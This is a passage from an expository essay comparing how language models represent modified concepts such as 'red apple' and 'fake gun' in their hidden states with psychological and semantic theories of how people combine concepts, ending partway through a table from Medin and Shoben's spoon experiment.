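# How neural networks represent modified concepts, compared with human conceptual combination

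## What a modified concept is, and three ways a network could represent one

A modified concept is what a phrase such as "red apple" expresses. The modifier ("red") narrows or changes what the head noun ("apple") stands for. Linguists and psychologists have disagreed since at least the 1970s about how people combine the two. The same question now arises in a more measurable form for large language models, which turn each word of their input into a long list of numbers. If those numbers carry anything like the concept of a red apple, researchers can check whether they are the numbers for "red" plus the numbers for "apple", a new set of numbers with no visible relation to either, or something in between.

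### Four phrases

A red apple is both red and an apple. Linguists call "red" an intersective adjective because the red apples are the overlap between the red things and the apples. Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, writes this condition as ‖A N‖ = ‖A‖ ∩ ‖N‖, where the double bars stand for the set of things an expression applies to.

A small elephant is an elephant and an animal but not a small animal, whereas a red car is a red vehicle. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) use this contrast to test language models in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*. An adjective is subsective if it guarantees only that the thing described belongs to the noun's category, so that ‖A N‖ ⊆ ‖N‖. "Skilful" is the standard example, since a skilful surgeon who also plays the violin need not be a skilful violinist. Whether "small" belongs in this group is less clear. Partee,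 following the philosopher Hans Kamp, suggests that words like "tall" may instead be intersective, like "red", but with a standard that comes from the context. A two-year-old and a group of linguistics students can each build "a really tall snowman", though the two snowmen will differ greatly in height.

"Fake" is usually treated as a privative adjective, meaning that nothing is both a fake gun and a gun (‖A N‖ ∩ ‖N‖ = ∅). "Alleged" is different, because an alleged murderer may or may not be a murderer. But if every gun were real by definition, it would be odd to ask "Is that gun real or fake?", and it isn't. Partee therefore proposes that "fake" temporarily widens "gun" to cover both real and fake guns, then picks out a subset of them, as any subsective adjective would. Her evidence comes from Polish, where speakers can move an adjective and its noun to opposite ends of a sentence if the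 adjective is "large" or "counterfeit", but not if it is "alleged".

An adjective's class can also depend on the noun it modifies. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) cites linguistic work in which the same adjective supports a subsective inference with one noun and a privative inference with another.

In "pet fish" the modifier is itself a noun, and a pet fish is both a pet and a fish, but what people picture is harder to explain. Many psychologists describe a concept as a prototype, which is a summary of its typical properties weighted by importance or, in spatial versions, the central point of a category. Typicality is how good an example of the concept people judge an item to be. According to Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, it depends mainly on how well the item matches the prototype. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than an ostrich,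 though both are birds. A guppy is a typical pet fish but not a typical pet or a typical fish, and philosophers have used this to argue that concepts cannot be prototypes.

Combining concepts can also change which properties apply. Hampton had people rate the properties of pets, of birds and of pets that are birds. The combined category inherited many properties from its parts (component properties), lost others, such as being cuddly (cancelled properties), and gained some that neither part had, such as living in a cage (emergent properties).

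### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-2-7b, for instance, splits "northeastern" into four pieces, none of which means north or east (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). The model gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a small network then transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, researchers also call it the residual stream state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

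One can picture a hidden state as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions in this space and that a hidden state is the sum of the directions for whatever concepts are present. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it as

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

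with one vector c for each concept. The best-known illustration is older than today's models: in some word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is roughly "man" minus "woman".

It is unclear how far this generalises. According to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of an early collection of such analogies but under 30% of a larger one. The weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, but the strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, has counterexamples. For instance, transformers represent the days of the week in a circle.

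Results also depend on which feature the researcher picks. In a model trained on the board game Othello, simple classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at recovering whether a square held a black or a white piece, but reached 99% when the categories were "mine" and "yours". Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can be tested only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset. I think the same limit applies to every claim about adjectives and nouns.

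Even where the linear representation hypothesis holds, a model could represent "red apple" in more than one way. If the model has concepts for "red" and "apple" but nothing more specific, it represents the phrase as the sum of their vectors. If it also has a concept for "red apple", with its own direction, the hidden state is still a sum of concept vectors, but it is no longer red plus apple.

### Where in the phrase to look

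Most current language models read from left to right. The attention step computes a weight for every pair of tokens, and a mask blocks every weight that points to a later token. Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, write the mask as a matrix with zeros on and below the diagonal and minus infinity above it; the minus infinities become weights of zero. The hidden state at "red" is therefore the same in "the red apple" and "the red car", at every layer. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) makes the general point that a shared opening gets identical vectors whatever follows it. In a phrase like "red apple", only the noun's hidden state can reflect both words, so in English we have to look for the combination at the noun or later.

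*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) provides direct evidence of the noun doing this. Rivière and Trott gave the Pythia family of models sentences in which a modifier fixes the sense of an ambiguous noun, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, one attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out the attention step) placed on average 0.76 of its attention on the modifier when processing the noun. Disabling the heads that behaved like this made the models worse at separating the senses, most clearly in the smallest model. They had to leave out the dataset's ambiguous verbs because the clarifying words came after the verbs.

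A researcher who reads the vector "at the noun or later" still has to choose which token to use. When a noun spans several tokens, only the last one has access to the whole word, and Feucht and colleagues found that in multi-token words and names this last token quickly loses information about the tokens before it, within the early layers. Failing to find "red" there doesn't show that the model has lost it, because later tokens can still attend to the word "red" directly. Some researchers read the vector at the full stop instead, reasoning that it collects information from the whole sentence. Others repeat the text so that the second "red" comes after the first "apple" and can attend to it.

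### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property, such as whether something is red, from a network's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information in an accessible form, but Lee and colleagues stress that the model may not use it to produce its output.

Steering vectors test whether a model uses a concept's direction. The researcher adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs and checks whether the output moves towards the concept. Results vary in reliability, partly because a concept's direction can change from layer to layer and directions for different concepts are rarely fully independent, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) observes.

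A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. It learns this dictionary without anyone having to name the concepts in advance. Each entry is called a latent and is either active or inactive on a given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

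Latents may stand for single properties or for combinations. A conjunction latent stands for a combination such as "red triangle" as a whole, not for "red" or "triangle" alone. A dictionary has room for only a limited number of these. A thousand adjectives and ten thousand nouns make ten million pairs. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly twelve million to cover those pairs and everything else a model might represent.

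### One formula, three hypotheses

Suppose a researcher collects the hidden state at the noun for every pairing of some adjectives with some nouns, averaged over many sentences. Each of these vectors can be written as

h(A,N) = m + a(A) + n(N) + g(A,N)

Here m is the average over the whole table, a(A) is the average for adjective A minus m, and n(N) is the average for noun N minus m. The interaction term g(A,N) is whatever remains. The formula is true by construction for any network. The hypotheses make different predictions about g.

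A made-up example with a single number in place of a vector shows how this works.

| | apple | car |
|---|---|---|
| red | 9 | 5 |
| green | 3 | 3 |

The overall average is 5. The "red" row averages 7, so a(red) is +2, and the "apple" column averages 6, so n(apple) is +1. These add up to 8 for "red apple", but the actual value is 9, so g is +1. Going from green to red adds 6 for apples and only 2 for cars. If g were zero everywhere, the change would be the same for both.

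On the additive hypothesis, g is near zero. The prediction that sets it apart is that swapping the adjective moves the vector by the same amount in the same direction whatever the noun:

h(red, car) ≈ h(green, car) + h(red, apple) − h(green, apple)

Three corners of the table then determine the fourth. Because a and n are separate functions, "house" can have one vector as a modifier and another as a head noun, so a sum can distinguish a house boat from a boat house. Zhang and McCoy study a more general scheme, the tensor product representation, which multiplies a vector for each word by a vector for the slot it fills and adds up the results. The scheme is additive in the sense used here when the modifier and the head noun each have a fixed slot. On simple sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, it captured over 60% of the variance in three large language models. That is a lot for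 such a simple rule, but something else may account for the rest.

On the new-point hypothesis, g dominates and follows no rule, so the location of "red apple" can't be worked out from "red" and "apple". Its distinctive prediction is that no method, however flexible and however many other pairs it has learned from, should be able to predict the location of a pair held back from the analysis. Usage-based linguists such as Joan Bybee and Adele Goldberg have proposed a partly similar idea about humans, that people store frequent phrases whole even when the parts predict the meaning. The hypothesis is hard to confirm, since a failure to find a rule may only mean that researchers tried the wrong ones.

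The remaining possibility is that g is substantial but obeys a rule, and the leading candidate is that the adjective acts as a function on the noun. The idea comes from formal semantics. Partee recounts how Richard Montague, Kamp and others concluded around 1970 that adjectives in general take the meaning of a noun and return the meaning of the phrase, because no overlap of sets could handle "false" or "alleged". In vector terms, each adjective could be a matrix M_A that multiplies the noun's own vector v(N). Subtracting the averages, as in the table, leaves

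g(A,N) = (M_A − M̄)(v(N) − v̄)

where the bars mark averages over adjectives and over nouns. The interaction disappears only if all the adjectives treat the differences between nouns alike. Otherwise it can be as large as one likes, and yet anyone who knows the matrix for "fake" and the vector for "gun" can compute it. So the prediction is a split result: the plain sum misses, while a rule fitted to "fake" with forty nouns succeeds on the forty-first. Partee's stretched noun would look like this, since "gun" contributes something different after "fake" than after "red".

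A model could represent different phrases in different ways. It could add a vector for "red", apply a function for "fake" and keep a separate point for a fixed expression like "hot dog". The evidence is uneven, because most computational work on building phrase meanings from word vectors does not discuss privative adjectives like "fake", according to *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025).

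Researchers usually report the size of g as a share of the variation in the table (one sixth in the example above). *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses this share to check whether the effects of a task and of a token simply add. Averages over a limited number of sentences contain noise, which inflates g. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, correct for this by splitting the sentences in half and counting only what appears in both halves. They apply the formula to the noun and verb uses of words such as "walk" in six models. The interaction is under 1% of the total before the first layer and between about 5% and 24% at the last.

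The interaction's share can be much higher. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports that in a task where models have to bind properties to entities, it grew from 9–22% in shallow layers to 49–82% in the middle ones. For syntax, it stayed below 10% throughout. These results are not for adjective–noun phrases, and I would not assume the same numbers apply there. But they suggest that whether g is small depends on the layer and the kind of combination.

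### Vectors, dictionary entries and meanings

People often treat three questions as one when they ask whether a model's concepts are "additive". The first is whether the vectors add, which is a question about g. The second is whether the dictionary entries add, which is a question about an SAE and depends on whether "red apple" activates the latents for "red" and "apple" or a conjunction latent. The third is whether the meanings add, which is a question about the phrase itself. The meanings in "fake gun" don't add on any theory, since a fake gun lacks much of what makes a gun a gun.

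Any of these answers can differ from the others. An additive vector can still activate a conjunction latent, because training a dictionary can favor a single latent for a common pair. Conversely, a dictionary can describe a phrase with two separate latents while the interaction lies in the part of the vector it fails to reconstruct. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% could lie in that part.

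An additive hidden state is not evidence that a model misunderstands privative adjectives such as "fake", because later layers are nonlinear and can respond to a combination but to neither part alone. Suppose the hidden state for "fake gun" is exactly the sum of a "fake" direction and a "gun" direction. Let x be 1 if "fake" is present and 0 if not, and let y be the same for "gun". A single unit in a later layer can compute x + y − 1, with any negative result set to zero. It outputs 1 for "fake gun" and 0 for "fake" alone, "gun" alone, or neither. If that output lowers the probability of "fired" as the next word, the model has treated a fake gun as something that does not shoot, even though its hidden state was a sum.

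A network can also produce an interaction when the parts of a meaning simply add. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which the parts combined by addition. Networks with only linear steps cannot produce an interaction from such input, but networks with a nonlinear step did. The interaction was tiny (about half a percent of the total in the widest networks) but detectable in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A small g can therefore come from the architecture rather than the meaning, so "near zero" in the additive hypothesis has to mean small, not absent.

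A model's answers also don't always reflect the information in its vectors. Dhar and colleagues trained probes on twelve models and recovered the correct adjective–noun inferences at above-chance rates in all of them. But the same models answered direct questions erratically, and their answers often got worse with larger model size or with training to follow instructions.

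## Theories of how people build a combined concept

Psychologists and philosophers were debating whether people work out the concept of a phrase from the concepts of its words long before anyone could examine a neural network's hidden states. Much of the debate concerned the guppy, which is a typical pet fish but not a typical pet or a typical fish. The resulting theories are specific enough to predict which parts of the vector for "apple" should change when "red" modifies it, and one also predicts by how much.

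### The pet fish argument

In ordinary set theory a thing is either in a set or not, but in fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, it can belong to a set to any degree from 0 to 1. The degree to which it belongs to two sets at once is the smaller of its degrees of membership in each. Since typicality also comes in degrees, most defenders of prototypes adopted this rule for combining prototypes, but Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1981 that it doesn't work.

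Smith and Osherson, in *Conceptual Combination and Fuzzy Set Theory*, illustrate the problem with a guppy that scores 0.70 as a pet and 0.80 as a fish. The rule gives

c(pet fish) = min(0.70, 0.80) = 0.70

so the guppy should be a worse pet fish than it is a fish. Intuition points the other way. A guppy is close to a perfect pet fish, say 0.95. Other simple rules do no better: multiplying the two degrees gives 0.56, and averaging them gives 0.75. Even the larger of the two, 0.80, is too low, and fuzzy set theory already uses the larger degree for "pet or fish".

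Smith and Osherson showed people pictures of 48 objects so that they wouldn't have to rely on their own intuitions. Three separate groups of twenty people rated how well each object fitted an adjective such as "brown", a noun such as "apple", or the combined phrase, on a ten-point scale. When the adjective counts against the noun, as "brown" does with "apple", the average ratings were 6.93 for the adjective, 3.54 for the noun and 8.52 for the phrase. The minimum rule predicts 3.54 for the phrase, which is about five points too low. The rule was also off by 1 to 1.5 points for phrases like "red apple" and "sliced apple". It held only when the picture plainly didn't match the adjective, because almost everyone then rated both the adjective and the phrase near zero.

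The rule uses scores for how typical the guppy is as a pet and as a fish, but not the reasons for those scores. The guppy is a less typical pet because it has no fur and a less typical fish because it lives in a house, but neither property makes it a less typical pet fish. To account for this, a theory must combine the properties of the two concepts, not just the two scores.

### Whether concepts can be prototypes at all

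Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The red Herring and the pet fish*, went much further and argued that concepts can't be prototypes. They regard this as about as certain as anything in cognitive science. People can understand an unlimited number of phrases they have never met, and anyone who understands "purple apple" and "red ball" also understands "red apple" and "purple ball". The standard explanation is that concepts are compositional, which means that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. But the prototype of a pet fish doesn't seem to follow from the prototypes of a pet (something like a cat or dog) and a fish (something like a cod or trout).

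People judge a guppy to be a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or a fish. This seems to conflict with the rule that a thing's membership in a combined concept is the lower of its memberships in the two parts. *Prototype theory and compositionality* (Kamp and Partee, 1995) tries to limit the problem by separating typicality from membership. On this view, a guppy is fully a pet and fully a fish, so its membership in "pet fish" is min(1, 1) = 1 and there is no paradox. A rule for membership doesn't have to explain how typical the guppy is.

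Kamp and Partee also proposed a replacement for fuzzy logic. Suppose a man is a borderline case of "tall", with a membership of 0.5. Fuzzy logic then makes "he is tall and he is not tall" half true, when it ought to be false. Kamp and Partee instead consider every acceptable way of drawing the line between tall and not tall. The contradiction is false wherever the line is drawn, so it counts as false. A person's degree of tallness is the share of these lines that put him on the tall side. If the borderline region runs from 170 to 180 cm, a man of 172 cm is tall to degree 0.2.

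Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, agrees that typicality and membership are different measures but argues that both depend on the same information, similarity to the prototype. He compares them to judgements about the notes on a piano, which both depend on pitch. Above some pitch everyone calls a note high, so membership stays at 1, but even higher notes are better examples of a high note. Similarly, he argues, membership levels off sooner than typicality as similarity to the prototype increases. A curve of this shape closely fitted earlier data on 482 items in 17 categories. He also asks what would put borderline cases in order on Kamp and Partee's account. Height can order the borderline cases of "tall", but nothing obvious except similarity explains why people count tomatoes as fruit more readily than olives.

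An experiment by Hampton is a more direct problem for separating typicality from membership. Hampton gave 36 people a list of 43 activities and asked them which were sports and which were games. Four weeks later the same people decided which were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". They accepted 25% of the games they had not counted as sports and 54% of the sports they had not counted as games. Chess, for example, was judged to be a game and not a sport, but was later accepted as a sport which is a game. The opposite inconsistency, rejecting an activity they had placed in both categories, occurred only 11% of the time. These were yes-or-no judgements of membership, so the problem remains even if typicality is set aside.

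Hampton answers Fodor and Lepore by giving up strict compositionality. In *Typicality and Compositionality*, Hampton and Jönsson acknowledge that their approach presupposes a non-compositional understanding of concepts, and they defend it by how much it explains about typicality and illogical reasoning. They then need another explanation of how people understand new phrases. They can say that people combine prototypes by general procedures that also draw on knowledge of the world, but whether that is enough depends on what the procedures are.

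### Selective modification: what "red" does to "apple"

The most precise proposal is the selective modification model, which Smith, Osherson and colleagues presented in *Combining Prototypes* (1988). They represent a noun's prototype as a list of attributes, such as colour and shape, each with a set of possible values, such as red, green and brown for colour. Each value has a number of votes for its salience, which is how common and noticeable it is in things of that kind. Each attribute also has a weight, called its diagnosticity, for how useful it is in telling the category apart from its rivals, as colour is for telling apples from oranges.

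These are the numbers in their example:

| Attribute | Diagnosticity in "apple" | Votes in "apple" | Diagnosticity in "red apple" | Votes in "red apple" | Votes for one particular red apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | red 25, green 5 | 2 | red 30 | red 30 |
| Shape | 0.5 | round 15, cylindrical 5 | 0.5 | round 15, cylindrical 5 | round 20 |
| Texture | 0.25 | smooth 25, rough 5 | 0.25 | smooth 25, rough 5 | smooth 30 |

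"Red" selects the colour attribute of "apple", moves all the colour votes to red, and increases the diagnosticity of colour. Shape and texture stay as they were. Colour becomes more diagnostic because the listener is now comparing a red apple with a green apple, where only colour matters, instead of an apple with an orange. The size of the increase, a factor of two here, is arbitrary.

To get the typicality of an object, the model compares its votes with the prototype's, one attribute at a time, using a rule from the psychologist Amos Tversky:

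similarity = Σ diagnosticity × (a × shared votes − b × votes only in the prototype − c × votes only in the object)

The sum runs over the attributes. With a, b and c all set to 1, the particular red apple compares with the prototype of "apple" as follows:

1 × (25 − 5 − 5) + 0.5 × (15 − 5 − 5) + 0.25 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 15 + 2.5 + 3.75 = 21.25

Against "red apple", only the colour term changes:

2 × (30 − 0 − 0) + 2.5 + 3.75 = 66.25

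The red apple therefore scores higher as a red apple than as an apple, which is the result that contradicted the minimum rule. The same calculation gives a brown apple a score of −53.75 as an apple and 66.25 as a brown apple. The brown apple gains 120 points and the red apple only 45, because "brown" moves all of the colour votes and "red" moves only five. The picture ratings show the same pattern. Phrases like "brown apple" gained about five points over the noun alone and phrases like "red apple" gained about one, and both ended up with nearly the same rating.

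These vote counts are invented, but Smith and colleagues also tested the model with real ones. Sixty students listed properties of 15 fruits and 15 vegetables, and the number of students who mentioned a value became its vote count. Other students then rated how typical each item was of phrases such as "red fruit" and "round vegetable". In two experiments, the predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.94 and 0.81 on average. These correlations are impressive for predictions built from a different task, but the model also had four adjustable parameters, and the two experiments used only "red" and "round". In an earlier experiment, the model predicted ratings poorly for "white fruit" and "long fruit", mainly because hardly any of the fruits were white or long.

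The best-fitting factor for the increase in diagnosticity ranged from 2.7 to 39. At 39, a "red vegetable" rating would be little more than a rating of redness. But people did take the noun into account. When the fruit lists also included vegetables and the vegetable lists also included fruits, how good an item was as a fruit or vegetable still predicted its rating for the phrase after controlling for the adjective (partial correlations of 0.54 to 0.87).

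The model treats words like "very" and "non" as multipliers. "Slightly" multiplies the red votes in "red fruit" by about 0.35, and "non" multiplies them by about −0.6. Because that multiplier is negative, a blueberry's being blue raises its score as a non-red fruit, and students did rate blueberries 9 out of 10 as non-red fruits. The model fits less well as phrases include more of these words, with the average correlation falling from 0.91 with none to 0.76 with one and 0.56 with two.

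The model's simplicity is also its main weakness. "Upside-down fruit" modifies an attribute that the fruit prototype doesn't contain. "Brown" probably changes more than an apple's colour, since brown apples tend to be shrivelled and less sweet, and people expect a wooden spoon to be larger than other spoons. Even "round" causes trouble. An object halfway in shape between a block and a ball seems a better round block than a round ball, but the model rates it equally good as either if both nouns have the same number of shape votes. Smith and colleagues suggest that some votes may stay on their original values, in which case the most typical round block would not be perfectly round. They had not tested this prediction.

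### Composite prototypes: merging two lists

"Red" plausibly names one value of one attribute, but "pet" involves several, since pets are tame, live in houses, have names and are not for eating. In *The combination of prototype concepts*, Hampton therefore starts with a full list of attributes for each concept, gives each attribute a degree of importance, and combines the two lists in steps.

First, the combined concept receives every attribute of both parents. An attribute necessary for either parent, as gills may be for fish, remains necessary. Any other attribute gets an importance between its importance for the two parents, such as the average. "Lovable" matters for pets but not for fish, so it matters moderately for pet fish. Attributes with low importance then drop out.

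People then check the list for consistency. If a necessary attribute conflicts with an optional one, they keep the necessary one, which is why they don't think of pet fish as breathing air. If two optional attributes conflict, the outcome depends on their importance, how well each fits with the rest of the list, and the context. If two necessary attributes conflict, people conclude that there is no such thing. For example, a fish that is also a bird would need both gills and lungs. To imagine such a creature anyway, perhaps for a science fiction story, a person must delete one of the two attributes.

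Applied to the pet fish, these rules give the following result:

| | Pet | Fish | Pet fish | Guppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | home | sea, lake or river | home | home |
| Eaten | no | often | no | no |
| Breathes with | lungs | gills | gills | gills |
| Limbs | four legs | fins | fins | fins |

The guppy matches "pet" on two attributes, "fish" on two and "pet fish" on all four. Counting matches therefore makes it more typical of "pet fish" than of "pet" or "fish", a judgement that fuzzy set theory could not produce.

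Hampton tested the inheritance rules by asking people how important each attribute was for the parents and for the combination. A weighted average of the two parents' ratings predicted the rating for the combination with a correlation of about 0.8. The ratings had a reliability of only about 0.85, so much of what the average missed was noise. Attributes that were necessary for a parent were nearly always necessary for the combination. For "pets which are birds", the prediction improved when it also included how well each bird attribute fitted with being a pet, as singing does and migrating doesn't.

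The weights were often unequal. "Sport" had more influence than "game" on what counts as both, and "bird" had more than "pet". In each case the dominant concept had a larger number of important attributes. If a combination has seven attributes, with five from one parent concept and three from the other (one is shared), an item's resemblance to the first parent will better predict its resemblance to the combination.

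The model also accounts for chess without any special mechanism. Hampton gives a schematic example in which concepts A and B have three features each, and an item needs two of the three to belong. The combination has all six features and requires four. An item with all three A features and one B feature therefore belongs to the combination but not to B. The features don't interact in this example; the extra A feature makes up for the missing B feature. Illogical judgements about combined categories, whether by people or language models, are therefore not evidence of an interaction term on their own, because a sum followed by a threshold can also produce them.

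The merging cannot produce emergent properties. Hampton suggests two ways they could arise. People may remember actual examples, which is probably how they know that pet birds live in cages. They may also invent a property to settle a conflict between the concepts. On hearing of a pet skunk, someone might infer that a vet has operated on it. In a pilot study, he asked people to describe impossible objects, and they often invented properties in this way. Some said that a fish that is also a vehicle would be steered by control wires in its brain. Others said that furniture that is also fruit would be replaced every week because it would rot.

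### Background knowledge and other constraints

This kind of reasoning is central to the concept specialization model, which Cohen and Murphy proposed in 1984. In this model, a noun's concept has slots that a modifier can fill. In "expert repair", "expert" fills the slot for who does the repairing. Even choosing the slot requires knowledge. A hand wound is a wound to a hand and a gun wound is a wound from a gun, but Hampton points out that the roles can swap, since "hand repair" can mean repair by hand and "gun repair" can mean repair of a gun. So no fixed rule attached to "hand" or "gun" covers both pairs.

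Murphy then added a second step in 1988, in which people use what they know to make the combined concept coherent. For "apartment dog", they first work out that "apartment" refers to where the dog lives. They then infer that the dog is probably smaller, quieter and better behaved than most dogs. They infer that it is quieter from what they know about thin walls and neighbours, since neither "apartment" nor "dog" supplies that property.

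This covers far more phrases than selective modification does, but it predicts much less. Without an account of which knowledge people will use, one can nearly always find some knowledge that explains a result afterwards. Smith and colleagues see no basic conflict between the two models. They suggest that people may combine prototypes quickly and then, in some cases, refine the result more slowly with general knowledge.

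In *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts*, Del Pinal relies on a similar division to answer Fodor and Lepore. He sets two conditions for prototypes to be compositional. The features of a phrase's prototype must all come from the prototypes of its parts, and the same operation must apply to every phrase with the same structure. Selective modification meets both, but emergent properties seem to violate the first. For example, people in one experiment listed spiked tyres as a feature of an "arctic bicycle", though spiked tyres are typical of neither the arctic nor bicycles.

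Del Pinal replies that people use their knowledge before and after they combine concepts, but not during the combination itself. Beforehand, the context selects among the many features that people already store with a word. In one experiment, "gold" brought yellow to mind when the sentence made colour important, but not when it was about how easily gold bends. In "pet fish", "fish" would bring to mind small ornamental fish, and "pet" something to look at more than something to cuddle. Afterwards, people improve the result through general reasoning. People in the bicycle experiment had time for this, since there was no significant time limit and most took several minutes to produce their lists.

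Del Pinal limits the role of knowledge partly because listeners can't reinterpret words however they like. "Mary stopped the apple" cannot mean that she stopped eating it, even when that would be the obvious thing to say. This is good evidence of limits, although it concerns verbs and their objects. The defence is weakest at its first step, because the more features a word stores, the easier it is to claim that an apparently new one was there all along. Experiments that limit people's time could separate quick combination from slower reasoning, but Del Pinal says the existing ones do not settle the matter.

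Costello and Keane's constraint model specifies what makes an interpretation good but allows many ways of reaching it. The model generates candidate meanings for a phrase and keeps those that best satisfy three constraints. The meaning should involve properties that are diagnostic of both words, be plausible given what the listener knows, and be informative, adding something to the head noun. For "cactus fish", the meaning "a prickly fish" satisfies all three. A green fish is less good because many things other than cacti are green, a fish that lives in dry sand is implausible, and a fish that is alive is uninformative. The model suits unfamiliar pairs of nouns, which often have several reasonable meanings, better than it suits phrases like "red apple", which have few.

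Diederik Aerts and Liane Gabora use the mathematics of quantum theory to describe a concept as a state that changes with context. In Aerts's later work, an item's membership in a combination is roughly the average of its memberships in the two concepts plus an "interference" term, which can be positive or negative. The guppy's average is 0.75, so an interference of 0.20 would bring its membership in the combination to 0.95. The main criticism is that researchers set this term separately for each item, using the same ratings they want to explain, so a good fit is weak evidence about how people combine concepts.

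### How "fake" changes "gun"

None of these models was designed for privative adjectives. Smith and colleagues say that their model cannot handle "fake apple". A fake apple keeps the colour and shape of an apple but not its texture, taste or origin, so "fake" would have to change several attributes at once and leave others unchanged. The attributes it changes would also have to depend on the noun, since a fake passport can have the right texture.

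Partee's proposal that "fake" widens the meaning of "gun" to cover fake guns as well as real ones is part of a more general account of when a noun's meaning changes. In her work with Kamp, listeners normally fix the noun's meaning first and then fit the adjective to it, as with "tall". They also try to interpret a word so that it applies to some of the things under discussion and not to others. These two habits conflict in "fake gun", because if "gun" covers only real guns, "fake" applies to none of them. Partee's view is that listeners then follow the second habit and widen the noun's meaning. They widen "lion" in the same way in "stone lion", except that there the material forces the change.

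On this account, the answer to "Is a fake gun a gun?" is no if "gun" has its usual meaning and yes if the listener is still using the stretched meaning. When two people, or a person and a language model, disagree, they may therefore be using different meanings of the noun rather than misunderstanding "fake".

The proposal is about which things the noun covers and doesn't specify which properties they keep. Prototype models can help with the properties. In Hampton's model, people can make sense of a robot cat or a stone lion by deleting an attribute that is normally necessary, such as being alive. Deleting a requirement widens the category, so this may be the same stretching, described in terms of properties. Del Pinal argues that phrases like "fake gun" support the idea that nouns contain prototypes, because "fake" could not keep the appearance and remove the function if "gun" were a single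 unstructured symbol.

### What each theory predicts for a vector

Selective modification translates almost directly into vectors. Each concept is a vector with one entry for every value of every attribute, and each entry is the value's votes times the attribute's diagnosticity. In the worked example, "apple" has 25 for red and 5 for green, "red apple" has 60 for red and 0 for green, and "green apple" has 0 for red and 60 for green. Replacing "red" with "green" therefore moves 60 units from the red entry to the green entry.

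For a noun with as many colour votes but only a fifth of the diagnosticity for colour, the same swap moves 12 units, which is in the same direction but a fifth as far. Under the additive hypothesis the distance would also be the same, so selective modification implies an interaction term. This term lies entirely within the colour entries, and its size depends on how much colour matters for the noun. "Red" adds up the noun's colour entries, doubles the total and puts it all on red, which a matrix can do. Selective modification is thus a special case of the idea that an adjective is a function on the noun. The entries of a hidden state aren't labelled, so a researcher would first have to find the directions for colour and then check whether "red" leaves the other directions unchanged.

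The composite model predicts a merged attribute list. Most of the combined concept's vector should be close to a weighted sum of its two parents' vectors, with more weight on the dominant parent. The modifier should contribute many properties rather than one, so "pet" should shift a noun's vector along directions for habitat, diet and affection together. The interaction should appear where attributes conflict or where one of them is necessary. It should therefore be larger for "pet fish" than for a more compatible pair, and within "pet fish" it should be larger for breathing than for being lovable. Because attributes drop out below some level of importance, no single matrix for "pet" would fit every noun exactly.

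If people build the concept from background knowledge, as in concept specialization, the vector for "apartment dog" should differ from the vector for "dog" in size and noise, even though neither word refers to those properties. The change should also vary with the noun, since an apartment plant is no quieter than other plants. A researcher who fitted a sum, or a matrix for "apartment", would find a large remainder and might mistake it for a separately stored point for the phrase. Researchers can use unfamiliar phrases to distinguish stored points from the use of background knowledge. A model can't have stored a point for "apartment ferret" if it has never encountered the phrase, but it can still infer that the animal is probably quiet. The constraint model also predicts that the vectors for a phrase with several reasonable meanings, like "cactus fish", should vary more across contexts than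 those for "red apple".

On Partee's account, "gun" after "fake" should supply its shape but not its ability to fire, so the difference between a gun and a toaster should not be the same after "fake" as after "red". If combination comes first and reasoning later, as Smith and colleagues and Del Pinal suggest for people, a language model might show something close to selective modification in its earlier layers and the effects of knowledge in its later ones. The order of layers is only an analogy for the order of human processing in time, but researchers can test the prediction by measuring the interaction term at each layer.

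## Experiments on how people understand modified nouns

In the selective modification model, "wooden" changes only what a spoon is made of. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, thought this was too simple, because people who hear about a wooden spoon probably also imagine a larger one. Each of their three experiments tested a different way an adjective might change more than the model predicts.

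### Wooden spoons, grey clouds and straight bananas

The first experiment used 20 nouns, each with two pairs of opposite adjectives, such as small and large, or wooden and metal. Students rated how typical each combination was of the plain noun and of the noun with an adjective from the other pair. One group of about a dozen students gave these average ratings:

| | Small spoon | Large spoon |
|---|---|---|
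| As a spoon | 7.58 | 5.42 |
| As a wooden spoon | 2.33 | 7.25 |
| As a metal spoon | 7.75 | 4.67 |

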